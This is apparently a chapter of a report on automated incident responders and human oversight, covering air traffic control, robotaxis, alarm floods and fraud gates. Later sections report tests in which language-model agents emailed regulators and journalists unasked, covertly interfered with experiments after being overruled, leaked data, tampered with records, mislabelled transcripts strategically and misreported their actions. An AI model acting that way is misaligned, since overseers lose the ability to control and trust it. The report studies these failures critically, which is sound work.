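| 09:06 | The on-site team first contacts the on-call specialist | 34 minutes |
| 10:12 | They agree that the specialist should come in | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin | 2 hours 28 minutes |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives | 3 hours 15 minutes |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts its design expert | 3 hours 21 minutes |
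| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out | 4 hours |
| 12:39 | NATS and the software's supplier start a call | 4 hours 7 minutes |
| 12:58 | The supplier tells NATS how to isolate the plan | 4 hours 26 minutes |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 5 hours 55 minutes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end | 9 hours 31 minutes |

Restarting the software did not help, because the plan stayed at the front of a queue in the message system that feeds the software. Each time the two systems reconnected, the message system sent the same plan and the software shut down again. NATS's engineers knew each system well, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, better understood how the two worked together. Within 19 minutes of the start of the call, the supplier suggested moving the plan to another queue.

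The engineers had followed their escalation procedure, trying the remedies available at one level before calling the next. Nobody had sole charge of the incident. The procedure named the people to call, but the pace of escalation depended on how long each level took to run out of ideas. A time limit would have worked better. NATS estimates that restrictions become necessary about two hours after automatic processing stops, so the engineers should have called the people most likely to find the fault long before then.

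Automatic processing resumed 108 minutes after the supplier joined. If NATS had called the supplier an hour into the failure and the fix had taken just as long, processing would have resumed at 11:20, more than an hour before the stored data ran out. This estimate may be optimistic, because the engineers' earlier work helped the supplier rule out several causes.

NATS managed the overload safely by cutting the number of flights. It agreed a limit of 360 an hour from 11:00 and lowered it in steps to 30 an hour at 13:00. The panel found no reported safety incidents directly caused by the failure. But the disruption affected over 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. It cost airlines about £65 million, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

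NATS estimates that keeping a specialist on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. Even if this prevented the whole loss, it would pay for itself only if such failures otherwise happened at least once every four to nine years. The panel thought year-round cover might not be justified and recommended considering it for busy periods. A rule to call the supplier after, say, 30 minutes would probably cost far less.

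### Whether one plan could safely have been set aside

NATS argued that stopping everything was the safest response. The software could not tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and the error kept it from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The supplier added that later messages can change an earlier plan, so losing the first message may corrupt the updates.

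These are good reasons not to discard a plan, but the software could have set it aside for a person. NATS already had staff who corrected the few plans that the software rejected. The system supplies data to controllers about four hours before they need it, so someone would have had time to enter this plan by hand. The software could have held any updates to the plan, in order, until then.

To guard against many faulty plans, the software should have a limit on how many it may set aside. It could, for example, continue after one failure but stop if three plans failed within ten minutes. It had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of circumstances, so a single failure was much weaker evidence of general corruption than several close together would have been.

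The panel concluded that the design should have isolated the plan. This was technically possible, since NATS found in tests in June 2024 that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent the same plan to staff and carried on with the rest. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the program in 2021, and NATS had not known that the check existed. Isolating the plan would still have been safe only if someone entered it before the aircraft arrived, so the software should also have escalated it with a deadline and warned a supervisor if nobody had picked it up.

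### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. When traffic lights are dark, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, treat the junction as one where every driver must stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo's filing to the state's utilities commission (2026), the car then stays where it is until someone answers.

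Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars. On an ordinary day a short wait does little harm, while an error in a junction could kill someone. During the power cut, however, hundreds of cars reached traffic signals that were out in the same few hours.

By Waymo's account, its cars had no notable problems with dark signals for the first few hours. Waymo began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

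Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreports these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars and that emergency crews moved two.

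*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows how those waits affected other people. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Seven of the reports concerned blocked public transport, including one vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff think they were too busy to record many other incidents.

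Waymo's hotline for first responders, the route for reporting a stranded car, also failed. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut caused both the cars' requests for help and the incidents that dispatchers were calling about, so the two queues grew together. An earlier warning came in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response.

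Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or people on duty, so it is hard to say how undersized the team was. KQED reported that by March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

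A made-up example shows how such a team can become overwhelmed. Suppose 800 cars share operators who can answer 1,000 requests an hour, and each car normally sends one request an hour, so the operators keep up. If a power cut makes every car send a request after each 15 minutes of driving, the queue grows until the average wait is 33 minutes and about 550 cars are standing still. It stops growing there because waiting cars cannot send new requests.

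Doubling the number of operators would still leave about 300 cars waiting at any moment. Letting the cars cross three-quarters of the signals without asking would return requests to the normal rate and almost eliminate the waits. How safe this is depends on how well the cars judge dark signals alone. The 7,000 crossings suggest they usually judged them well, but an unknown number of those crossings followed a confirmation.

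Real streets can be worse than this example, because one waiting car can trap others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking one another. An operator who takes requests in the order they arrive may clear a car that is stuck behind another still waiting for an answer. It would be better to show the operator the whole jam and ask which car should move first.

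### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and lets one decision replace many separate confirmations. But if someone marks the wrong area, many cars will act on the same false information, so the mark should expire unless a person renews it.

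At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives also described better staffing during serious incidents but could not say how many people the company had added. The fire and emergency departments had recommended connecting the cars directly to the city's "avoid the area" messages, but the representatives would not commit to doing so.

California's rules now go further. Under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can send electronic orders that keep driverless cars out of an area. The DMV issued the rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

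Answering within 30 seconds would have spared the dispatchers their long waits, but it doesn't guarantee that the car gets moved. A fire official told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, so crews have to do it. A stronger rule would also set a time limit for clearing the road. The electronic orders depend less on anyone answering a phone, since officials can send one instruction that covers every car in the area.

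These changes have not ended the problem. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in November during heavy rain and flooding. Its cars had again caused some traffic backups. Five days later, the company stopped all service in San Francisco before the next storms arrived, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

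Stopping early is sensible when the company can foresee a surge that its operators could not handle. Passengers lose their rides, but most can travel another way, and a parked car needs no decisions from an operator. Power cuts and earthquakes come without warning, so the cars also need a default that gets them out of traffic without help. For instance, a car could pull over at the nearest safe place if no answer came within a minute. A car already stuck in a junction may have nowhere safe to pull over, which is a reason for cars to request help before they reach one.

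### Alarm floods in control rooms

In a control room, one fault can raise hundreds of alarms because many instruments measure its effects. On 24 July 1994, after an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, the control system showed a closed valve as open. Flammable liquid built up over several hours, escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds.

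HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the control screens lacked a proper overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The operators had plenty of information about individual symptoms but little help in seeing that more liquid was entering one part of the plant than leaving it. A shutdown rule based on that imbalance would not have required anyone to read 275 messages.

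Industry guidance now limits how many alarms one person should receive. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, both treat about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 defines more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. If the Milford Haven operators shared the alarms equally, each received about 125 every ten minutes.

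These figures are rules of thumb, because an alarm that needs a phone call takes longer to handle than one that needs a single switch. They are still useful for design because they set a limit per person. If an engineer adds 100 sensors, the operator may have an impossible job even if each sensor has a reasonable threshold.

The usual remedy is to group alarms that share a cause and show the operator the probable cause first. But the software may hide a second, unrelated fault in the group, so the display should keep the individual alarms available and highlight any that the main fault does not explain.

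Computer security teams face a slower version of the same problem. In a 2023 Vectra AI survey of 2,000 security analysts, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Vectra sells software that reduces alerts, so its figures may be too high. But if even a third of alerts go unread, the system's default action when nobody responds determines the outcome in more cases than most designers would expect.

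### Reviewers who approve what the machine suggests

A person who answers every case in time may still add little, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. This tendency is called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 46%.

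The radiologists had no backlog and were reading the kind of images they had trained to read. A remote operator with 200 cars waiting has an additional reason to approve whatever the next car proposes. The experiment suggests that human confirmation is weak protection if the person sees the machine's answer first, though it does not show how often remote operators defer to the car.

A high approval rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the machine is usually right. To test the reviewers, a bank can mix old cases with known outcomes into their work, attach wrong recommendations to some, and count how many of those errors they catch. If they catch 20 out of 100, the bank should use that rate when it sets its thresholds.

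The bank can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation. This takes longer, which matters when a team is working near capacity. If the extra step cuts the team's capacity from 60 cases an hour to 55, and 50 cases arrive an hour, the average turnaround doubles from six minutes to 12. The bank could reserve the step for large payments and a random sample of the rest, and send fewer clear cases to reviewers.

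## How language-model agents react to suspicious events

A language-model agent could do much of the reading that overloads human reviewers, and it can interpret context that no fixed rule covers. A fraud model scores the £9,000 transfer on features such as the amount and the age of the recipient's account. An agent could also read the advertisement for the car and the customer's messages to the seller, and detect that the seller has changed his story.

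An agent can also take any action its tools allow, including ones its designers did not plan for. A relay can only open its breaker, but an agent with access to email can write to the customer, her employer, the police or a newspaper.

### Letting a model's verdicts trigger isolation

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested what happens when a language model's verdicts on security alerts lead directly to action. The test simulated a 200-person company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, and 73 attacks over a day and a half. For each alert, the model read up to 25 of the underlying events and some background on the person or machine involved. It then gave a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.

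A response simulator turned the verdicts into actions. If the model called an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, the simulator immediately isolated the account or machine. If the model called the alert benign, the simulator closed it. It sent all other alerts to a person. Canale compared this policy with human review of every alert and with a stricter version that required a confidence of 0.95.

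| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day | Automatic isolations a day | Wrongful isolations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | – |
| Automatic from 0.8 | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic from 0.95 | – | – | – | 14 | 1.3 |

The comparison of the two thresholds covers only the isolations. The simulated human reviewers worked with realistic delays, but nobody measured real ones.

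Automation acted about 20 minutes sooner but contained only about half as many attacks. The detectors raised alarms on only 39 of the 73 attacks, so no policy could have contained more than 39. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from attacks that the model dismissed. In a related experiment, two of Google's Gemini models sorted the same alerts. One closed every alert on 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and the other did so on 17. Raising the threshold for isolation cannot help contain an attack that the model has already classified as benign.

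Whether the extra speed is worth the missed attacks depends on how long an attack continues if nobody stops it. If every attack does the same damage per minute and the medians are close to the averages, automation prevents about 340 minutes of damage across 17 attacks but leaves 15 more running. It does more harm than good if those 15 last, on average, over 22 minutes longer than they would have under human review.

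The stricter threshold made little difference. Over the day and a half, the daily rates amount to about three wrongful isolations out of 24 at a threshold of 0.8, and two out of 21 at 0.95. The stricter threshold therefore led to about one fewer wrongful isolation, but also about two fewer correct ones.

The models' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether they were right. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Smaller models that Canale trained for the task output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so a confidence threshold could not separate their good verdicts from their bad ones.

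The simulated company also suffered far more attacks than a real one would. If attacks were 100 times rarer and ordinary activity stayed the same, the 0.8 policy would still isolate two innocent accounts or machines a day but only about one real attacker a week. More than nine in ten isolations would then be mistakes.

Canale had better results when fixed rules limited what the model could decide. In the recommended design, the most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close the others only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, this cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without hiding any of the 127 detected attacks from analysts. In three further runs, the model hid four of 128. Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

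### Drastic action that nobody requested

The model in the containment test could choose only from a short list of verdicts. Agents with broader tools have taken much more surprising steps. In May 2025 Anthropic described several in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it tested the model. When testers showed the model serious wrongdoing by its users, gave it access to a command line and told it something like "take initiative", it frequently took very bold action, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement.

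In one test, Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional drug company. Its instructions were to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. A simulated user asked a simple, loosely related question. While answering it, the model found documents about a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. It emailed American regulators, copying in a news organisation, before the user had a chance to intervene.

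The scenario was highly artificial. The documents left little doubt about the fraud, and the instructions came close to inviting the email, although Anthropic saw similar, less extreme behaviour with subtler prompts. In a broader set of 414 simulated conversations, a classifier flagged 58 with Opus 4 (14%) and 36 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. Not all of these actions were reports of wrongdoing. Many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so 14% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

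In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a testing tool in which one model simulates the users and software that the tested model deals with, and another scores the result. Researchers gave agents in fictional organisations routine tasks, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and put evidence of wrongdoing among the files. The agents had powerful tools and explicit permission to act independently.

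Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about 0.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for attempts to report wrongdoing. These averages are not the share of runs in which a model sent a report. Scores fell most when the researchers removed the instructions that gave the agent freedom to act, and GPT-5's dropped below 0.05. They also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

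Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they were responding to a familiar kind of story rather than to actual harm. If so, an agent may react to secrecy and worried emails even when the facts are innocent, much as a simple relay reacts to a high current whatever its cause.

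An agent can also reach an alarming conclusion when nobody has planted any wrongdoing. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) asked models to run a simulated vending machine with $500 and a $2 daily fee. The agents could email suppliers, search the web, and use a helper to stock the machine and set prices. In one of five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived before they had, so it had nothing to stock. It wrongly concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the fee, the model tried to contact the FBI.

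The same model ended with an average net worth of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task reached $844. A good average is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it has misunderstood its situation. We can't estimate how often current models make such errors from one run of an old model, but the run illustrates how a small mistake about a delivery can grow if the agent builds each conclusion on the last without checking the first.

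### What audits found in 2026

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the simulated conversations more realistic, partly because models that recognise a test may behave more cautiously than they would in real use. Several models then took unprompted initiative less often, probably because the suspicious material now appeared later, among more mundane content, and some models missed or ignored it. The earlier tests may therefore have overstated how often agents would intervene in practice. However, a responder that overlooks buried evidence could also miss real anomalies.

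The same audit found that OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to act without being asked. xAI's Grok 4 did so repeatedly, then misrepresented what it had done when questioned. An operator can often correct an unwise action, but only after finding out about it, and a log that the agent cannot edit is more reliable than the agent's own account.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for newer models. The team, which includes Anthropic researchers, ran each model 20 times in several fictional workplaces. In one, the agent had objected to an experiment on another AI model, and the project lead had overruled it. In another, the agent found evidence that its company was overstating a new model's safety, and the company's leaders told it to drop the matter.

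| Model | Changed or stopped the experiment and said so | Did so covertly | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
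| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The models often interfered with internal work but rarely sent information outside. The table is a poor basis for ranking them because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them against particular models. Opus 4.7 interfered least with the experiment but disclosed information most often, so a good result in one scenario may not carry over to another. Even a model that disclosed nothing in 20 runs could have a true disclosure rate of up to about 16% in that scenario.

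In an earlier version of the disclosure scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its concern with the team and then with the leaders, and accepted their decision. After the new model's launch, the head of evaluations resigned and the older test results disappeared. The agent tried to email outside auditors, but its permissions blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, explained which outside channels she could use and helped her word a post. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that the case raised questions about people's ability to control AI. The case also shows a limit of permissions, since an agent blocked from sending a message may persuade a person to send it.

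Another scenario put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had omitted a $35,000 payment to himself from the figures for investors. In one run the model helped him and altered the record of the payment. In another it refused to send investors the misleading figure. In a third it passed the facts to the lawyer handling the closure, and later warned investors although the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues did not count such leaks, but they found that GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs. Training an agent to take less initiative could make matters worse if the training also makes it more willing to help with fraud.

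Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it still treats drastic action as an unresolved problem in its recent system cards. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on overly aggressive actions and examines what happens inside the model when it takes destructive ones. In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which intervened in five of the 20 runs of the experiment scenario. The summer audits predate Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, so the audits' counts may not hold for the newest agents.

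### Why agents misjudge what they see

An agent usually sees only part of the situation. The $35,000 payment might be theft, or the board might have approved it in a meeting whose minutes are on another computer. More background helps. When Canale removed information about people's roles, working hours and on-call duties, one model left 21% of attacks open for analysts, down from 30%, and its false positives did not decrease.

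Agents also have few ways to check what they read. A bank's analyst can phone the customer, but an agent reading about falsified drug trials cannot visit the hospital or interview the staff. It can only search for more documents, which may repeat the first one's mistake. Being able to check is not enough, since the vending-machine agent had a tool that listed the stock in its storage.

Someone may also have planted the evidence. The researchers invented all the wrongdoing in these tests, so every email to a regulator was a response to documents written to provoke it. A business rival or angry employee who could add a memo to a shared folder might provoke a real agent in the same way. The designer can reduce this risk by requiring support from a source that the memo's author could not have altered. Payroll records provided such support for HMRC's claimants.

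When many companies use the same model, one misreading can produce the same action everywhere. Suppose 2,000 firms' agents read accounts from the same bookkeeping program, and an update begins labelling directors' ordinary expenses as personal transfers. If that label is enough to make one agent alert the tax authority, all 2,000 may do so on the same morning. Asking the model for a second opinion offers little protection. When Canale reran one Gemini model on 169 alerts, at the setting meant to make its answers repeatable, every alert got the same verdict as before. Even when a model's answers vary, they all come from the same training.

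How a model's verdict will be used can also affect whether the model gives the right one. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its operator, using 18 transcripts in which the other model had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when the instructions implied that a truthful label would be used to discourage such refusals, and in 3% when they implied that a false label would have that effect. The researchers had chosen topics that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels.

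A similar problem could arise in a bank. When calling a payment fraudulent would freeze someone's wages, an agent may understate the likelihood of fraud to prevent the freeze. The bank can reduce this problem by asking the agent only how likely fraud is and using a separate rule to choose the action. The agent may still infer how the bank will use its answer, so the bank should also test whether the agent's estimate changes with the consequences.

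### Whether an agent should act alone

A bank that lets an agent hold certain payments has authorised those holds in advance, even if no person approves each one. The dispute is about steps nobody has authorised, such as writing to a regulator or locking a user out.

One argument for letting an agent intervene against clear and serious harm is that it may be the only witness willing to act. In the drug-trial scenario, the company's leaders planned to hide the adverse events and destroy the original data within days. Raising the matter with them would only have warned them. A human employee might be right to go to the regulator, and Anthropic acknowledges that reports by agents could in principle help prevent some large-scale harms. The rule for choosing between two actions also supports intervention, because it sets a very low threshold for reporting when silence could lead to thousands of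 deaths.

But that rule needs a reliable probability, and an agent that reports clean water as pollution does not have one. Suppose one company in 100,000 is hiding something this serious, and agents report 90% of such companies and 0.1% of honest ones. Fewer than 1% of the reports would then be true. With enough lives at stake, a report could still be justified if the regulator had time to investigate each one. But thousands of false reports would use up that time, and a company could not undo the harm of an accusation that had reached the press.

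The opposing view is that an agent should raise its concern or decline to continue, and leave outside action to people. OpenAI and Anthropic take broadly this position in their written rules for models. The strongest argument for it is that these steps are easy to reverse. If the agent has misunderstood, the user loses some time but can finish the task another way. Leaking private files cannot be undone, and Lynch and colleagues note that it could put a user in serious legal danger. They consider refusal safer because the agent may be wrong about the user's guilt.

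An agent's refusal to send a founder's misleading notice can still leave the victims unprotected. The founder can send the notice himself, and the agent's objection may show him which record to delete. Limiting an agent to internal objections works worst when the people who receive them are responsible for the harm.

An organisation can answer much of this criticism without relying on the agent to be right. It can give the agent an independent person to escalate to, such as an outside auditor who does not report to the organisation's managers. The auditor can check original records, question people and decide whether to contact a regulator. The organisation could also keep copies of deleted files for 30 days, so that a guilty manager could not destroy the evidence as soon as the agent objected.

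Some organisations will provide no such route, or their leaders will control it. Confining the agent will then sometimes allow a serious harm that it could have prevented. Confinement is still the better rule for current agents, because in tests they have acted on harmless facts and treated the same fraud in opposite ways from one run to the next. None of these tests measured how often an agent's report about a real organisation would be correct. Independent reviewers could start to measure this by recording how many of the concerns agents escalate to them prove justified. If an agent's concerns almost always proved justified, there would be a stronger case for giving it more freedom, at least for the kinds of harm reviewers had checked.

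## Writing the responder's rules

Whether a bank uses a simple fraud model or a language-model agent, someone has to write down what the system may do. An instruction such as "freeze suspicious accounts and review them promptly" leaves a programmer to guess how much suspicion is enough, how long a freeze may last and what happens if nobody reviews it. A specification answers these questions for every action before the first alarm.

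The example below covers a British bank's outgoing payments. The thresholds come from the costs used earlier, with a wrongful block costing £400. For each action, the table also fills in the five choices for a block and the deadline for an answer.

| Action | Evidence required | Largest scope | Longest duration | Who is told | Who can reverse it | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
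| Flag | Fraud probability of at least 0.0025 | One payment | 90 days | Fraud reviewers | Any reviewer | The flag expires |
| Escalate | At least 0.01 | One payment | 30 minutes | The analyst on duty, then a deputy after 10 minutes | The analyst or deputy | Becomes a hold if the evidence allows one; otherwise the payment goes ahead |
| Hold | At least 0.01, and a specific suspicious fact about this payment | One payment | End of the next business day, or four business days with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | The customer, at once, with reasons | Any analyst, at any hour | The payment goes ahead |
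| Block a payment | At least 0.975, support from an independent source, and legal grounds to refuse | One payment | Until reversed | The customer, at once, with reasons | Any analyst, at any hour | The payment stays refused; any complaint goes to a manager after four hours |
| Block an account | The same evidence for at least two payments | One account, with £300 left available | 24 hours, or seven days from a recorded human decision | The customer, at once, and the fraud manager | Any analyst, at any hour | The block ends |

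Suppose the £9,000 transfer for the car has a fraud probability of 0.08. The responder escalates it, and the payment waits. Neither the analyst nor the deputy answers within 30 minutes, so the responder looks for a specific suspicious fact. It finds that the recipient's account is three days old, so it holds the payment and tells the customer why. She sends the seller's advertisement, and an analyst releases the money that afternoon. If nobody had looked at the case, the payment would have gone ahead at the end of the next business day.

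The block in the last row gives the responder less power than an ordinary block, because it ends after a day unless a person extends it. The bank also needs an exception to the notice column, because the law sometimes forbids telling a customer about a suspicion.

Several of the numbers, such as the £300, are judgements that a consumer group or fraud investigator might dispute, but they can do so only if the bank has written the numbers down.

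### Three rules a machine can check

A program can check a rule automatically if the rule refers only to things the bank records, such as times, amounts and names. Three rules for the example could read:

1. No account stays blocked beyond 24 hours without a recorded human decision. At every moment, either the account has been blocked for at most 24 of the previous 168 hours, or a named member of staff has decided within those 168 hours to keep the current block.
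2. The responder does not act on old evidence. Whenever it holds or blocks something, it has calculated the fraud probability within the previous 60 seconds and confirmed, as part of the same step, that nobody has cleared the case.
3. The responder blocks no more than 40 accounts in any 60 minutes without a person's approval.

The 24-hour rule adds up all the hours an account is blocked, because a limit on each single block would let the responder lift a block after 23 hours and 59 minutes and impose another one a minute later. The disadvantage is that after a full day's block the responder can't block the same account again for several days without asking someone, even if new fraud appears, though it can still hold individual payments.

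The rule must also work if the responder crashes. The simplest way to ensure this is to store an expiry time with each block in the payment system, so that the block ends even if the responder is no longer running.

The rule about old evidence would have prevented the worst of Bank of America's freezes in December 2020, when the bank acted on alarms up to ten weeks old. Evidence can also go out of date within a single operation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this happened at Amazon's cloud-computing company in October 2025. Several copies of one program update the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually delayed. By the time it wrote its list, another copy had installed a much newer one. The old list replaced the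 newer one, and a clean-up routine then deleted the old list because of its age. Programs could no longer reach the database through its main address in the region, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

The program had made the right check, but too early. If it had compared the two lists as part of the write, it would have found that its own list was out of date.

### A model that proposes and a gate that permits

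A fraud model or agent is too complicated to test on every possible input, so a bank cannot be sure that it will always follow these rules. The bank can instead have the learned model propose an action based on the evidence, and use a short, fixed program, called a gate, to check the proposal against the specification. The gate either permits the action or passes the case to a person.

The gate works only if the model cannot bypass it, so the bank should give the password that lets a program freeze accounts to the gate, not the model. The gate should also look up facts itself. If the model proposes a hold because the recipient's account is three days old, the gate should read the account's age from the bank's records, since the model may have misread a document or relied on a forged one.

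De Silva and colleagues put two gates into their agent for repairing small networked computers. One, the confidence gate, normally requires the most likely cause of a fault to have a probability of at least 0.70. The threshold falls to 0.55 when two measurements are abnormal at once, and to 0.50 when three or more are. The researchers lower it because several symptoms together usually fit several causes, so the most likely cause may not reach 0.70 even when it is clearly ahead of the others. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.70 would then do nothing while the service collapsed.

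The consistency gate never relaxes. It calculates a score for the proposed repair:

score = −ln P(service recovers after the repair) + average shift in the model's other expectations

The agent may act only if the score, which is the sum of two terms, is below 3.85. The first term is larger when the repair is less likely to restore the service. It is 0.69 for a 50% chance and 3.0 for a 5% chance. The second term is large when the repair would greatly change the model's predictions for the rest of the computer, which suggests that the model represents the situation poorly.

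The researchers tested the agent only in simulation, on a device that streams video. Each version faced 10,002 faults, divided equally among network problems, overloaded processors and exhausted memory.

| Agent | Repaired the fault | Took a destructive action | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 46.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Same model without gates | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| With both gates | 34.1% | 0% | 65.9% |

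The 62% repair accuracy mentioned earlier is an average score that gives partial credit for escalating, and the agent actually repaired about a third of the faults. It escalated every processor fault and almost every memory fault, so nearly all its repairs were to the network. The gates prevented about as many good repairs as destructive ones.

The zero in the table is also partly a result of how De Silva and colleagues chose the limit. They set it at 3.85, the boundary between safe and unsafe kinds of fault in the same simulator, so it was likely to separate them there. The boundary could be different on real equipment. The researchers also did not test what the larger computer would do with the escalated cases.

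A bank should hesitate before copying the relaxed threshold. Several anomalies at once may come from one serious attack or from one corrupt data feed. If the feed is corrupt, the bank would lower its standard of evidence just when its evidence had become worse. It could reasonably accept a lower probability for a short hold, but the limits on how much harm the responder can do should stay fixed, as the consistency gate does.

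Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) give their language model even less authority in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*. Their system responds to security alerts on school and university networks, where blocking one shared address can disconnect many innocent users. Fixed rules determine an alert's severity and the response before the model receives the alert. The model only writes an explanation and advice for the administrator, who must approve the response to a medium-risk alert.

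A separate program makes all changes to the firewall, the barrier that blocks network traffic. It checks a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again immediately before acting. If the system crashes partway through an action, it restarts and checks whether the firewall change took effect instead of repeating the action. If it can't tell, it leaves the case to a person. A payment responder needs the same rule, since repeating an interrupted refund could pay someone twice.

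Huynh and colleagues tested the system on one personal computer with simulated alerts. The fixed rules chose the expected response in all 30 cases at or near their thresholds. To test whether the language model added anything, the team ran ten invented alerts three times each with the model and three times each without it. The written analysis passed every automatic check in all 30 runs without the model but in 18 of 30 with it, even though a filter had corrected the model's output every time. The analysis also took about 38 seconds longer with the model.

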